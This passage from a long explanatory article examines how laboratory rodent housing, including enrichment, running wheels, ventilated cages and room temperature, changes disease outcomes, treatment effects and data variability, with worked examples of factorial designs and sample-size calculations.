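Many of the underlying studies had weak methods. Only 35 per cent reported that the people measuring the outcomes did not know how the animals had been housed. Sixty per cent reported assigning animals to groups at random, but only two studies explained how. Among studies of animals that shared cages, 55 per cent treated each animal as an independent data point even though the experimenters had assigned whole cages to a type of housing.

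Cait and colleagues argue that these faults cannot explain the results. The largest estimate they knew of suggests that unblinded measurement inflates effects by 0.19, much less than the differences in the table. Counting cage-mates separately makes studies look more precise than they are, so they also repeated the analysis without weighting studies by precision, and the results hardly changed.

Publication bias is harder to rule out. Some small studies reported very large effects, from about 3 to over 7 standard deviations, and no small studies reported similarly large effects in the opposite direction. Cait and colleagues removed nine of these extreme results and still found an average difference of 0.74 across all the diseases. This doesn't account for unpublished studies, so the true average may be lower still. However, reducing it to zero would take a great many unpublished studies,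 and the mortality data showed no sign of publication bias.

A more serious problem is that the meta-analysis largely compares rodents that could run on a wheel with rodents that could not. Cait and colleagues sorted 160 disease comparisons by what the better cages provided and the conventional ones lacked. A running wheel was the only such resource in 78 of them and one of several in another 64, so only 18 comparisons did not involve a wheel. In the mortality data, 23 of 34 comparisons involved only a wheel.

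Cait and colleagues conclude that conventional cages cause distress, but the disease and survival data could also be explained by a lack of exercise. Exercise might protect a rodent's heart, brain and mood even if an animal without a wheel is not distressed. The cause matters for welfare, because a sedentary animal may not be suffering, but it matters less to an experimenter who wants a healthy subject, because the animal in the conventional cage is less healthy either way.

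Two-thirds of the studies did not adequately describe their conventional cages, so Cait and colleagues assumed that these met the legal or recommended minimum for the country and year. Of the 71 studies that did describe them, 57 provided neither nesting material nor shelter in those cages. Laboratories that already give their mice a good nest may see smaller effects.

Cait and colleagues found no eligible studies of asthma and too few of viral infection to analyse. In two of the infection studies, dengue was less severe in conventionally housed animals. Dengue does some of its damage through inflammation, so an immune system suppressed by stress might do less harm, but two studies are too few to establish that dengue is an exception.

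### How much enrichment is enough

Cait and colleagues could not tell which cage improvements helped most. Animals with only a wheel did about as well as animals that also had nesting material and other things to do. The researchers suspected that poor reporting had hidden a real difference, because most studies did not record how the animals used what was in their cages.

In 2024 the same group published an update that covered 271 studies in 208 articles and counted how many kinds of resource each cage offered. The kinds were extra space, complexity, nesting material, shelter and wheels, according to *Stress Reduction For Rodents In Laboratories*, a summary by the animal advocacy organisation Faunalytics. Even one or two made disease less severe. The Animal Welfare Institute's *More Enrichment Makes for Healthier Rodents* reports that health improved linearly as the number of kinds rose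 from one to five.

The trend comes from comparing different studies, and laboratories that provide five kinds of resource may differ from those that provide a single wheel in other ways, such as how carefully they handle their animals. A trial that randomly assigned cages to have one, three or five kinds would be better evidence. The data allowed the group to examine at most five kinds. They suggested that other things could help, including burrowing material, chances to forage, fresh plants and something to gnaw.

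The straight line differs from Bailoo and colleagues' finding on stereotypies, which only the most elaborate housing greatly reduced. Both results could be correct because they concern different outcomes. A wheel may protect a mouse against heart disease without removing its reasons for chewing the bars. Balcombe, in *Laboratory Environments and Rodents' Behavioural Needs*, concluded from the literature that enriching small cages reduces behavioural problems but does not eliminate them, and argued that housing would have to change substantially.

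In *Finding Mr. Right*, Anandarajan, Cai and Mason (2026) raised twelve pairs of brothers from 4 to 12 weeks of age. One brother in each pair lived in a conventional cage, which was not strictly barren because it had bedding, a paper cup and two kinds of nesting material. The other lived in a much larger cage with a wheel, shelters, climbing structures, hammocks and pine cones. The researchers then let females choose between the brothers in a T-shaped maze, with one brother behind wire mesh at the end of each arm.

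Females spent 1.5 times as long near the brother from the larger cage and sniffed him for nearly twice as long. Females raised in conventional cages showed the same preference, so they were not simply choosing what was familiar. The brothers' body weight, testis weight and a physical marker of testosterone did not explain the preference.

Female mice usually prefer healthy males, so the females may have detected a difference in condition that the researchers did not measure. But the maze also contained soiled bedding from each male's cage, so the females may have been responding partly to smells from the furnishings. The experiment used one strain and only twelve pairs of brothers, but it suggests that adding nesting material to a small cage does not make the mice in it equivalent to mice from much better housing.

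### Conventionally housed controls as a treated group

In housing experiments, researchers usually call the animals in standard cages the control group and those in enriched cages the treated group. Sherwin, an animal welfare researcher at the University of Bristol, argued in 2004 that this can be the wrong way round, because if standard cages harm animals, the animals in them should count as a treatment group.

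Sherwin thought valid data had to meet three conditions. The animals should be physiologically and behaviourally normal, unless the study is about abnormality. Other laboratories should be able to repeat the result. Unidentified influences should not change it. Experimenters tend to assume that animals in standard cages are normal, and Sherwin gave examples where this looked doubtful.

In one study, researchers raised mice from birth either in small, opaque cages without objects or in large, clear cages with objects and visual patterns on the walls. As adults, the mice from the enriched cages had 18 per cent sharper vision but were no better at learning locations. Many behavioural tests depend on vision, so an experimenter could mistake poor eyesight for a difference in anxiety or memory. Sherwin and Olsson found that mice from barren cages gave themselves more of an anxiety-reducing drug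 than mice from enriched cages, which suggests that they were more anxious to begin with.

*Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* reports that mice in individually ventilated cages without shelters had tissue changes typical of chronic cold stress, and that results such as tumour growth also changed. The review concludes that researchers should not assume responses in existing housing are normal without evidence. *Using Mice to Model Human Disease* adopts Barbee and Turner's name for the problem, an "uncontrolled vivarium experiment", which runs alongside the one the scientist designed.

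Sherwin compared laboratory cages with hen cages. People who assess hen cages nearly always measure how many eggs the birds lay, since the cages exist to produce eggs. Laboratory cages exist to produce data, but hardly anyone assesses them by the quality of that data. Sherwin proposed that funders or ethics committees could ask for evidence that a cage yields results with good external validity.

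Cait and colleagues go further and call conventional housing a deprivation treatment, which experimenters should use only to model chronic stress. They think regulators should classify this housing as a stressful procedure, which in the European Union would put it in the "moderate" severity category. Laboratories would then have to justify the cage itself in an ethical review, which they usually don't have to do now if it meets the legal minimum.

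If a study finds better survival in enriched cages, its measurements are the same whether one says that enrichment lengthens life or that bare cages shorten it. The wording does affect which kind of housing a scientist has to justify, and Greenough and Benefiel disagreed with Würbel on that question.

### Abnormal compared with what?

Calling an animal abnormal requires a standard of normality, and the enriched cage is not an obvious choice. *The IMPROVE Guidelines*, on research with animal models of stroke, point out that even enriched cages always fall short of the wild, where animals can find mates, roam through complex spaces and look for their own food. On this view, all laboratory animals are deprived, and those in enriched cages are just less deprived. The guidelines suggest that "enrichment increases neurogenesis" might be better phrased as "standard housing causes a deficit in neurogenesis"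 (the growth of new nerve cells).

Custom is no better a guide, since a cardboard tube that counted as enrichment 25 years ago now only meets basic recommendations, according to *Bored at home?*. If health keeps improving with each added kind of resource up to five, as in the follow-up by Cait and colleagues, even the best cage tested so far is unlikely to be enough to make animals normal.

Wild mice are not a satisfactory standard either. They face predators, parasites and hunger, and few experimenters would want them as subjects. Although laboratory mice have bred in captivity for many generations, Török and Bárdos reject the argument that the cage has become their natural environment. They say domestication changed some traits, such as fear of people and the response to stress, but left others largely intact. Laboratory mice still try to build nests, explore and avoid aggressive companions,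 but most cages give them little opportunity.

Gygax, Fortes and Voelkl (2024), in *Rattling the cage*, compared mice in conventional laboratory cages with mice in pet cages. Those in pet cages ran more, mostly on a running disc, and spent much of their time hidden in deep bedding, while those in laboratory cages climbed on the bars more and performed more stereotypies. This suggests that mice are not fully adapted to bare cages, since they would then presumably have little use for deep bedding.

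The abnormal-animal argument doesn't require a perfect standard of normality, because an animal that dies earlier, gets larger tumours or sees less well is in worse condition than it could be. The evidence from Cait and colleagues shows that animals in conventional cages are in worse condition, at least compared with animals in cages that contain a wheel. It doesn't show that animals in the best enriched cages are normal.

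Defenders of the conventional cage can also argue that its animals resemble many of the patients for whom scientists test drugs, who are sedentary, overweight and under stress. A rat kept in a small box all its life may be more like a typical stroke patient than a rat with a wheel and a hammock. Cait and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that a drug that works only in conventionally housed animals could still help people who are chronically stressed or overweight, though perhaps not those who are fit and content. They coined the acronym CRAMPED for typical research rodents: cold, rotund, abnormal, male-biased, poorly surviving, enclosed and distressed.

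Animals in barren cages may resemble sedentary patients, but a resemblance that nobody designed or checked is a weak basis for a model. Not all patients are sedentary, and those who are do not usually live in rooms that are too cold for them without any means of keeping warm. To model inactivity, an experimenter can give animals nests, shelter and company but no wheel, and compare them with animals that also have a wheel. Cait and colleagues suggest using housing in this way to separate the effects of exercise, warmth and novelty.

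If an experimenter only compares treated with untreated animals, the cage matters only if it changes the treatment's effect. Cait and colleagues say their meta-analysis cannot settle whether it does, because it compared the health of animals in different cages, not how treatments affected them.

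## Experiments in which housing changes the result

Experimenters can test whether housing changes a treatment's effect by varying both in the same experiment. Researchers have done this with mutations, drugs, stress and disease. Sometimes the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in better housing, and sometimes housing changed only the baseline.

### Crossing a treatment with housing

The usual method is the factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. If the factors are a mutation (present or absent) and the cage (barren or enriched), the experiment needs four groups of mice. In the invented example below, each mouse explores a familiar object and a new one. A mouse that remembers the familiar object spends more than half of its exploration time with the new one.

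| Time spent with the new object | Normal mice | Mutant mice | Effect of the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barren cage | 65% | 50% | −15 points |
| Enriched cage | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

A laboratory with only barren cages would report that the mutation eliminates this kind of memory, and a laboratory with only enriched cages would report a small deficit. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, here 10 points. If the mutants in enriched cages had scored 55 per cent instead, enrichment would have raised every score by 5 points and the mutation would have lowered scores by 15 points in either type of cage, so there would have been no interaction.

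A significant deficit in barren cages and a non-significant one in enriched cages do not prove an interaction between mutation and housing, because the two deficits may be almost the same size. The experimenter has to compare them directly. With n mice in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of s among mice treated alike, the mutation's average effect across both cages has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between its effects in the two cages has a standard error of 2s/√n. If s is 10 points, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points requires 32 mice in all, while the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the effects requires 128.

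A test's limited range can also make housing and a mutation appear to interact when they don't. If normal mice already score as high as the test allows, better housing can raise only the mutants' scores, and the mutation will seem to matter less in enriched cages.

A result that appears in barren cages but not in enriched ones may be false, meaning that it would not recur even in barren cages, for example because it arose by chance. If it does recur in barren cages but not elsewhere, it is local. Calling it a fact about understimulated animals also requires evidence that the barren cage deprives them of something relevant to the result.

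### Memory without NMDA receptors

NMDA receptors are proteins on nerve cells that help strengthen the connections between the cells, and neuroscientists think they are important for learning. *Enrichment induces structural changes and recovery from nonspatial memory deficits* (Rampon, Tang and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments on mice that lacked a key part of the receptor in CA1, a region of the hippocampus. These mice were already known to have poor memory of places. Rampon and colleagues wanted to know whether they would also fail other memory tests, and whether enrichment would help.

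The researchers randomly divided littermates aged six to eight weeks into two groups. One stayed in standard cages. The other spent three hours a day for two months in boxes 1.5 metres long, with toys, running wheels and small houses that the researchers changed every other day.

The mutants from standard cages did badly on three tests. They barely preferred a new object to a familiar one, even half an hour after training. They were worse than normal mice at remembering a food they had smelled on another mouse's breath, and froze less in a chamber where they had received a shock the day before. Each test used 11 to 17 mice per group.

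Enrichment helped the mutants in all three tests, but to different degrees. Their preference for new objects increased, though it remained well below that of enriched normal mice. In the food test, Rampon and colleagues judged the recovery complete, but the normal mice did not improve, perhaps because they were already scoring near the maximum. The shock test is better evidence of recovery, because normal mice also froze more after enrichment and the mutants still caught up.

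Rampon and colleagues also counted synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in CA1.

| Synapses per 100 cubic micrometres | Normal mice | Mutant mice | Effect of the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cage | 76.9 | 70.0 | −6.9 |
| Daily enrichment | 93.8 | 91.2 | −2.6 |

Enrichment added about 17 synapses in normal mice and 21 in mutants. The difference of 4.3 has a standard error of about 7.7, calculated from the published standard errors, so the table shows no sign of an interaction between housing and genotype. With only four to seven mice per group, the experiment could easily have missed one. New synapses evidently formed without the receptor, and they may partly explain why the mutants' memory recovered. Rampon and colleagues left open whether the extra synapses contributed to the recovery.

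The barren-cage result was real, since they found similar deficits in separate groups of mice for two of the three tests. They concluded that the receptor is critical for these kinds of memory, but their data support only the claim that it is critical for mice in standard cages. How much it matters in other housing is less certain, because they compared the groups in pairs and reported no direct test of the interaction.

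It is also unclear which part of the brain caused the deficit. According to the review *Can N-Methyl-D-Aspartate Receptor Hypofunction in Schizophrenia Be Localized*, the genetic tool used to make the first CA1 mutants later proved to act in most excitatory cells of the hippocampus and neocortex. This changes the explanation of the deficit, but housing still affected it.

Experiments on rats support the idea that enrichment can make up for a loss of NMDA receptor function. Murueta-Goyena and colleagues blocked the rats' receptors early in life with MK-801, the drug that Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues used to make mice run. *Environmental enrichment modulates parvalbumin interneuron deficits and plasticity-related signaling* reports that a short period of enrichment in adulthood restored the rats' spatial learning and improved their memory for objects.

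Bygrave, Masiulis and colleagues (2019) tested the interaction more directly in *Gene-Environment Interaction in a Conditional NMDAR-Knockout Model of Schizophrenia*. They removed the receptor from a different set of cells, inhibitory nerve cells in the forebrain. All the mice grew up with nesting material, a cardboard house and a tube. At four to six weeks of age, 13 moved to cages with a single cotton pad, while 20 kept their furnishings.

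Testing began six weeks later. Mutants from the sparse cages did badly on two tests of short-term memory, one for places and one for objects, while mutants from the furnished cages did as well as normal mice. The interaction between mutation and housing was significant in both tests. With 6 to 11 mice per group, though, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction only if it was at least about two standard deviations. Small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects, so the true interactions may be smaller.

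After a dose of MK-801, the mutants moved less than normal mice, partly because the drug repeatedly made them rigid, and this difference was larger among mice from furnished cages. Bygrave and colleagues suggest that the drug made mice from sparse cages more active, which hid the rigidity. A laboratory with furnished cages would therefore have missed the memory deficits but seen the abnormal drug response more clearly.

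### Open and ventilated cages

The experiment by Bygrave and colleagues varied both the furnishings and the ventilation. The sparse cages were individually ventilated, each with its own air supply, while the furnished ones had open tops. The researchers chose open cages to give the enriched mice more to hear and smell, but with this design the memory deficits could have come from the missing house and tube, the ventilation, or both.

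Other researchers have studied the ventilated cage itself. In 2014 Logge, Kingham and Karl found that the schizophrenia model mentioned earlier, mice with a mutation in the neuregulin 1 gene, behaved differently in such cages. In 2018 Mueller and colleagues reported that cage type changed the outcome in another model, in which an immune reaction in a pregnant mouse affects her offspring's development.

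The evidence on mice without mutations is mixed. Kallnik and colleagues, and Logge, Kingham and Karl in an earlier experiment, found that ventilated cages changed the mice's behaviour. Åhlgren and Voikar (2019) found no such change in three common inbred strains. Even if they are right about those strains, a laboratory could not assume that its mutants would also be unaffected.

These results hold for only one type of cage, but they do not show which type gives the better answer. An open cage is no more like a burrow than a ventilated cage is. An argument that ventilated cages produce abnormal animals would need evidence of harm, such as the signs of chronic cold stress found in mice kept in ventilated cages without shelters. Without such evidence, the comparisons support Würbel's argument about uniform conditions more than his argument about barren ones.

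### Delaying Huntington's disease in mice

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited disorder that damages the cerebral cortex and the striatum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Mice engineered to carry part of the human gene responsible develop tremors and other movement problems. Van Dellen, Blakemore and Deacon reported in *Delaying the onset of Huntington's in mice* (2000) that enriched housing delayed these problems.

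According to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, van Dellen and colleagues used 30 mice, 16 of which carried the human gene. All lived in large cages with ordinary food and bedding. From four weeks of age, 15 mice also received cardboard, paper and plastic objects, which the researchers changed every two days.

To test coordination, the researchers placed each mouse at the end of a suspended wooden rod, facing outwards. A healthy mouse can turn round and walk back to safety, but a badly coordinated one falls. By 22 weeks, only one of the enriched mice with the Huntington's gene had fallen. BioWorld reports this as 14 per cent, which implies that there were seven mice in that group and leaves nine in ordinary housing. The difference between the enriched and ordinary groups was highly significant.

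The brain measurements showed an interaction between the gene and housing. Among mice with the gene, the volume of brain tissue around the striatum was 13 per cent larger in those from enriched cages, while housing made no difference to this volume in normal mice. The gap between normal mice and mice with the gene was therefore smaller in enriched housing.

Later researchers found similar benefits. In *Enrichment slows disease progression in R6/2 Huntington's disease mice* (2002), Hockly, Cordery and Woodman used a strain in which the disease advances quickly. Even limited enrichment slowed the decline in these mice's ability to stay on a rotating rod, but their normal littermates improved markedly only with the most enrichment. Enrichment also slowed the loss of movement in a differently engineered strain, according to *Beyond Motor Deficits*.

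The size of the benefit is less certain. The review *Mouse Models of Polyglutamine Diseases in Therapeutic Approaches* describes the later effects as generally positive but moderate. In *Responses to Environmental Enrichment Differ with Sex and Genotype*, Wood, Carta and colleagues (2010) gave extra enrichment to mice already living in furnished cages, and the response depended on the animals' sex as well as on the gene. *Wheel running from a juvenile age delays onset of specific motor deficits* reports that a running wheel alone delayed only some of the movement problems and did not change the density of protein clumps in the brain. Exercise therefore does not seem to account for all the effects of enrichment.

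The early onset in ordinary cages was real, and other laboratories found the same pattern. Whether to attribute it partly to understimulation depends on which cage is taken as the baseline. Van Dellen told BioWorld that this was the first time the disease's onset had been delayed, which implies that enrichment is a treatment. Hockly and colleagues thought that standard cages sped up the disease and enriched ones returned it to a more normal rate. They concluded that mice from deprived conditions were unlikely to be a good model.

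Van Dellen hoped to find a gene that enrichment makes more active, and then a drug that would activate the same gene. If enrichment slows the disease itself, such a drug might help patients. If enrichment mainly repairs damage caused by bare cages, the drug might work well in those cages but do little for a patient who already leads a varied life. To find out which is true, researchers could give the drug or a placebo to mice in each kind of housing. If the drug helped only in bare cages, it would be compensating for the poor housing.

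### Tumours at room temperature and in the warm

Most laboratory mice live in rooms much cooler than they prefer. At 20 to 24 °C they have higher heart and metabolic rates and release more stress hormones, according to *Genomic, microbial and environmental standardization in animal experimentation limiting immunological discovery*.

In *Baseline tumor growth and immune control in laboratory mice* (2013), Kokolus, Capitano and colleagues compared cancer in mice kept at ordinary room temperature, about 22 °C, and mice kept at 30 to 31 °C. Fewer tumours formed in the warmer mice, and those that did grew more slowly and spread less. The review *Thermoneutrality and Immunity* describes this result for melanoma and for cancers of the colon, pancreas and mammary gland.

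The immune system seems to link housing temperature to tumour growth. Science News' *Cage temps change tumor growth in mice* reported that warm mice had fewer cells that suppress the immune response and more killer T cells, which attack tumours, active in the diseased tissue. Kokolus and colleagues' conference abstract *The impact of metabolic stress on anti-tumor immunity in laboratory mice* suggested that a cold mouse keeps warm using energy it could otherwise use to fight the tumour. Mice with tumours also sought out warmer places than healthy mice did, which suggests that they felt the cold more.

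Later work supports a related mechanism, in which cold makes mice release noradrenaline, a stress hormone that acts on a receptor on the suppressor cells. Mohammadpour and colleagues reversed the effect of the cold by disabling this receptor in mice with mammary tumours. If they are right, a drug that blocks the receptor should slow tumours more in cool mice than in warm ones, and a laboratory that tested it only at room temperature would overestimate its effect. A drug that relies on active T cells might instead look weak in cold mice, whose T cells are suppressed.

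Kokolus and colleagues showed that temperature changes how a tumour grows, a difference in baseline rather than in the effect of a treatment. Crossed designs can show whether housing also changes a treatment's effect. *Blowing Hot and Cold* describes how mice given lipopolysaccharide, a component of bacterial cell walls that imitates an infection, become colder at room temperature but develop a fever in the warm. A laboratory that used only one temperature would therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong for the other.

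Some cancer researchers now include housing temperature as a variable in their experiments. In *Acute radiotherapy-associated oral pain may promote tumor growth at distant sites*, the researchers gave mice either radiation or a sham treatment at both room temperature and about 31 °C, to check that their findings did not depend on cold stress. They warmed the cages with seed-starting heat mats, a cheap option for a laboratory without a warm room. *Housing Temperature Impacts the Systemic and Tissue‐Specific Molecular Responses to Cancer* compared mice with and without a colon tumour at the same two temperatures. Temperature affected their responses even though the mice had nesting material throughout, so a nest does not necessarily remove the effect of room temperature.

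Tumours do grow faster in cool mice, so the usual result is true, but only for mice under mild, constant cold stress. It is the clearest of these cases of a result about an animal whose housing does not meet its needs. People are comfortable at about 24 °C, so a patient in an ordinary room is not under the same cold stress as a mouse there. Kokolus and colleagues, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Antitumor Immunity Affected by Standard Lab Mouse Housing Temperature*, warned that studying mice "only at standard room temperature" may hide how strong the immune response can be, though they did not ask laboratories to abandon room temperature.

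Enriching the cage can also slow tumour growth. *Using Mice to Model Human Disease* summarizes work by Slater and Cao, who found that melanomas grew more slowly in mice from large enriched cages than in mice from ordinary ones. The enriched mice also had less fat and used more energy, so warmth was not the only possible cause.

### When housing changes only the baseline

Many comparisons show no interaction. Rampon and colleagues also trained mice to fear a tone, a form of learning that does not depend on the hippocampus. Enriched mice froze more when they heard it, but mutants and normal mice performed alike within each kind of housing. A laboratory with only standard cages would have reached the right conclusion about the mutation.

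Bygrave and colleagues also found no sign that housing changed the mutation's effect, using a maze in which mice had to remember which arm they had just visited. The mutants did slightly worse than normal mice in both kinds of cage, and enriched mice did better during the first three days of training, whatever their genes. Housing also changed how strongly mutants and normal mice alike reacted to a loud noise after a quieter warning sound. Because the groups were small, these results rule out only a large difference in how housing affects mutants and normal mice.

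Housing can change one of an animal's responses to a treatment without changing another. *Influence of environmental enrichment on rodents' brains* (Domínguez-Oliva, Hernández-Avalos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Del Arco and colleagues on rats that had spent a year in enriched or control housing. The researchers handled each rat for 40 minutes, a mild stress, and measured the chemical messengers dopamine and acetylcholine in the front of the brain. Dopamine rose by a similar amount in both groups. Acetylcholine rose from 44.6 to 61.7 nanomoles per litre in the control rats but did not rise significantly in the enriched ones.

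The dopamine result did not match that of another experiment by Segovia and colleagues, which used similar cages and the same kind of stress but found a smaller rise in enriched rats. The rats in that experiment had spent less time in their cages. Its comparison animals had lived alone, so the benefit may have come from company rather than from the wheels and tunnels.

Before the handling, the two groups of rats in Del Arco's experiment had similar acetylcholine levels, at 44.3 and 38.1 nanomoles per litre. An experimenter who tested only undisturbed rats would have concluded that housing did not affect acetylcholine. Similarly, an experimenter who tested only normal mice in the Huntington's experiment would have missed the effect of housing on brain volume, which appeared only in mice with the disease gene.

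## Whether enrichment makes data noisier and costs more animals

A scientist who accepts that housing can change a result may still prefer bare cages, believing that furnished ones make mice less alike. Each mouse may use a shelter or wheel differently, and Török and Bárdos note that dominant mice can get better access to nests and shelters than their cage-mates. If these differences make measurements more variable, experimenters will need more animals. But Török and Bárdos also suggest that enrichment might reduce variation, because a bare cage may push mice into extreme or unstable states and a controlled amount of complexity may steady them.

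### What extra variation would cost

The formula used earlier to estimate group sizes, n ≈ 16 × (s / d)², is a rounded version of this one:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the spread among animals treated alike (s above) and δ is the difference to be detected (d above). The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the difference is one standard deviation, n is 15.7, so each group needs 16 mice. If the standard deviation is 20 per cent larger among enriched mice, σ² rises by 44 per cent and each group needs 23.

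| Change in the standard deviation | Mice needed per group | Mice in a two-group experiment | Chance of detecting the effect with 16 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% smaller | 13 | 26 | 88% |
| None | 16 | 32 | 81% |
| 10% larger | 19 | 38 | 73% |
| 20% larger | 23 | 46 | 65% |
| 50% larger | 36 | 72 | 47% |

Extra variation adds more animals to a study when the expected effect is smaller. *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice* compares barren and enriched housing, and the researchers planned for an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. The formula gives 32 mice per group for an effect of that size, and they used 62 in all. If the standard deviation had been 20 per cent larger, they would have needed about 46 per group.

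Enrichment can also change δ, which may matter more. In the Huntington's experiment by van Dellen and colleagues, the gene had a smaller effect on brain volume in enriched mice. If better housing halved the effect of a treatment, the experimenter would need 63 mice per group, even if the mice were no more variable. Detecting the larger effect in bare cages would take fewer mice, but the result would overstate the effect in enriched mice.

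### Nine replicates in three laboratories

*Cage enrichment and mouse behaviour* (Wolfer, Litvin, Morf and co-authors including Würbel, 2004) reports the best-known test of the objection. Two laboratories in Zurich and Würbel's in Giessen each ran the experiment three times. Each of the nine replicates used 48 female mice, eight from each strain in each kind of housing, for a total of 432. The strains were C57BL/6J, DBA/2 and their first-generation cross.

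From weaning to nine weeks of age, half the mice lived in small cages with sawdust, food and water. The others lived in large cages that also had a shelter, and researchers added something new twice a week. According to *Environmental enrichment does not disrupt standardization* (Würbel, 2005), they removed tissues, straw, shredded paper, bark and food pellets hidden in the sawdust after a week, but left tunnels, branches, cardboard rolls and cardboard houses in the cages.

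At ten weeks every mouse took four behavioural tests. Three measured exploration and anxiety, including one on a raised ring-shaped maze. The fourth was the water maze, a pool 150 centimetres wide with a platform hidden half a centimetre under cloudy water. The mice had 16 trials over four days to learn where the platform was. On the fifth day the researchers removed it and let the mice search for a minute.

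The researchers then divided the variance in the results by source, separately for each kind of housing. Differences among mice of the same strain in the same replicate accounted for 40 to 84 per cent of the variance, averaging 60 per cent. The interaction between strain and laboratory, which measures how much the differences between strains varied across laboratories, accounted for an average of 7.6 per cent.

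Enrichment significantly changed within-group variation in only one of 20 measures, the number of droppings the mice left on the ring-shaped maze. The strain-by-laboratory interaction was larger in enriched mice for some measures and smaller for others, but none of these differences was significant. When the differences between strains varied across laboratories, they mostly varied in size, not direction.

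A non-significant difference does not prove that variation stayed the same, because a trial can be too small to detect a change. This one had 216 mice in each kind of housing, in 27 groups of eight. By a rough calculation, that is enough to estimate the ratio of the two standard deviations to within about 15 per cent for a single measure. The trial could therefore have missed a 15 per cent increase in the standard deviation of any one measure, which would raise the number of mice an experiment needs per group from 16 to 21. It is much less likely to have missed an increase of that size in most of the 20 measures.

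Enriched mice explored more and seemed less anxious in all three exploration tests, whatever their strain or laboratory. But many differences between strains depended on the housing. Switching to enriched cages would therefore change some results even if it did not make them noisier.

In an account of the trial written after his 2005 one, Würbel added that the enriched cages may have worked as well as the barren ones because they were just as standardized, with every enriched cage receiving the same kinds of items on the same schedule. The trial therefore provides no evidence about external validity, and Würbel still wanted experimenters to vary housing systematically to improve it. Richter, Garner and Würbel later regrouped these data to argue for such variation.

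The researchers expected their conclusion to extend to anatomy and physiology, because these are usually less sensitive to the surroundings than behaviour is. They left open whether the conclusion applied to males, which may fight more in enriched housing.

### Nests, shelters and larger cages

In *Environmental enrichment does not affect the variability of animal experimentation data*, Baumans (2003) had already reported a trial with males. She and her colleagues kept 216 mice of two strains in groups of four. Some cages had only sawdust, some also had nesting material, and some had nesting material, a nest box, a climbing grid, a gnawing stick and a plastic tube.

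After five weeks, the researchers gave some of the mice diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety, and watched how readily they left a dark compartment for a brightly lit one. The drug worked in one strain but not the other. Housing did not significantly affect the average results or the variation within groups.

Each combination of strain, housing and treatment had only 12 mice, so the estimates of variation were imprecise. Even with the data pooled across strains and treatments, a measure's standard deviation could have risen by about a quarter without the increase being statistically significant.

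Bailoo and colleagues tested 24 mice in each combination of strain and housing. They found no consistent relationship between the amount of enrichment and the coefficients of variation for anxiety, growth, food and water intake, stress hormone products and organ weights. In groups this small, the ratio between two standard deviations could range from about two-thirds to one and a half by chance, so the study is informative only about a general trend across many measures.

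They based their plan on published effects of 0.85 to 1.0 standard deviations, which require 16 to 22 mice per group by the formula above, so their 24 per group left little margin.

*Laboratory mouse housing conditions can be improved using common environmental enrichment* (André, Gau and colleagues, 2018) reports the broadest trial of simple enrichment. The researchers worked at the German Mouse Clinic near Munich, which runs mutant mice through a long series of standard tests. They wanted to know whether they could furnish the cages and still compare new results with years of data from mice in barren ones.

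The study used 360 mice, half of them male, from two strains. One group had only bedding, another also had a cotton pad to shred into a nest, and a third had the pad and a plastic igloo. The study repeated the experiment with three separate cohorts over 13 months and took 164 measurements, covering behaviour, blood, eyes, hearing, heart, metabolism and more.

| Share of measures affected | C57BL/6 mice | DBA/2 mice |
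|---|---|---|
| Average changed with enrichment | 43% | 55% |
| Average changed with sex | 73% | 90% |
| Average changed with cohort | 94% | 84% |
| Variation changed with nesting material | 58% | 57% |
| Variation changed with nesting material and shelter | 52% | 63% |

Variation rose on some measures and fell on others, with no clear tendency either way. Some of these changes are probably noise, because each cohort had only ten mice of each strain and sex in each kind of housing. If enrichment generally made mice more variable, increases should have outnumbered decreases across so many measures.

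Enrichment did change about half of the averages, but mostly by small amounts. In the open field test, for example, most of the changes in C57BL/6 mice were between 1 and 15 per cent, and they did not appear in every cohort. The date of the experiment mattered more than enrichment, even though the laboratory followed strict protocols. André and colleagues concluded that data from enriched cages could be compared with older data from bare ones.

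This is reasonable for a laboratory that tests treated and untreated mice side by side, since a small shift in both groups cancels out. It is riskier for one that compares new mutants with normal mice tested years earlier, although cohort effects already make that comparison doubtful. André and colleagues also tested only normal mice, so they could not see whether the furnishings would change the effect of a mutation or drug. They cite one such case, in which Macrì and colleagues found that the way mice were reared could affect whether a synthetic compound appeared to act like cannabis.

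The trial had other limits. The experimenters knew which mice had enrichment, though machines took most of the measurements. The researchers also treated the study as a broad survey and did not test for statistical significance.

### Coefficients of variation across 281 studies

Kentner, Speno and colleagues (2021), in *The Contribution of Environmental Enrichment to Phenotypic Variation in Mice and Rats*, looked for the same effect in published work. They searched for studies published between 2013 and 2018 that compared enriched rats or mice with a standard-housed group. They made 1,130 comparisons of the coefficient of variation from 281 of these studies, covering behaviour, anatomy, immune and organ function, molecules and the electrical activity of nerve cells. Enriched animals were generally no more variable than standard-housed animals.

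In some comparisons, enriched animals were less variable. Among animals that had also received a drug, surgery, a mutation or some other experimental treatment, the average coefficient of variation for behaviour was 0.67 in standard housing and 0.56 in enriched housing (p = 0.035). If these figures applied to an experiment designed to detect a treatment that changes the average by half, the formula would give 29 animals per group in standard cages and 20 in enriched ones, a reduction of about 30 per cent.

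The reduction in animals is much less certain than it looks. Based on the reported test, the true difference between the two coefficients could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.21, so the reduction could be almost nothing or about half. The figures also average very different measures, such as lever presses and time spent in a maze, and a few highly variable ones can dominate the result. A coefficient of variation can also fall because the mean rises, even if the animals differ as much as before. In that case, detecting a difference of a fixed size would take just as many animals.

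Kentner and colleagues found one result in the opposite direction, in animals that had received no experimental treatment. Enriched male rats had a coefficient of 0.60 for simple behaviours such as distance travelled, compared with 0.39 for male rats kept in groups in standard cages (p = 0.030). If this difference were real, an experimenter would need more than twice as many rats. But the researchers ran dozens of comparisons without correcting for this, so a few would be significant by chance. The general absence of a difference is better supported, and neither the lower variation in treated animals nor the higher variation in untreated male rats is a good basis for planning an experiment.

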